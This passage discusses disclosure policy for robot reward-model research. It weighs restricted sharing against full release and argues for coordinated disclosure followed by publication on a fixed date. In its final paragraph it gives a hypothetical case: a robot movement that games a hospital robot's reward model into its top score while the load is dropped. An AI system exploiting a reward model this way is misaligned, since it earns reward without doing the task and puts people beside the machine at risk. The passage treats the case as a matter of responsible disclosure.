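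Restricted sharing gives the full details of a finding only to selected groups. Guest and colleagues suggest it for findings that could improve both safety and capabilities, and think national AI safety institutes could pass the information between labs. The Singapore agenda cites competing aircraft manufacturers, which already share safety information, as an example of rivals cooperating without giving up much. Restricted sharing could work well for faults in reward models, because several companies may have the same faults if they trained on the same public recordings.

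The main objection to restricted sharing concerns who chooses the recipients. Companies may exclude competitors or critics, and a government institute may pass the details to its country's armed forces. Ball and Hackemann warn that a state can itself be the malicious actor, and they want independent auditors to see how developers train their models. People who work beside a robot also have an interest in knowing its faults, but they are unlikely to be among the recipients.

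Full release is the best default for most feedback research on robots. The methods are fairly easy to reproduce, many groups work on them, and outsiders have found important mistakes. Restricted sharing is better when a finding would let people exploit machines already in use. If a team discovers a movement that makes a hospital robot's reward model give the highest score while the robot drops its load, the team should tell the manufacturer and the hospitals first, then publish on a fixed date a few months later. Without a fixed date, the manufacturer would have little reason to hurry, and other companies might build the same fault into their robots.
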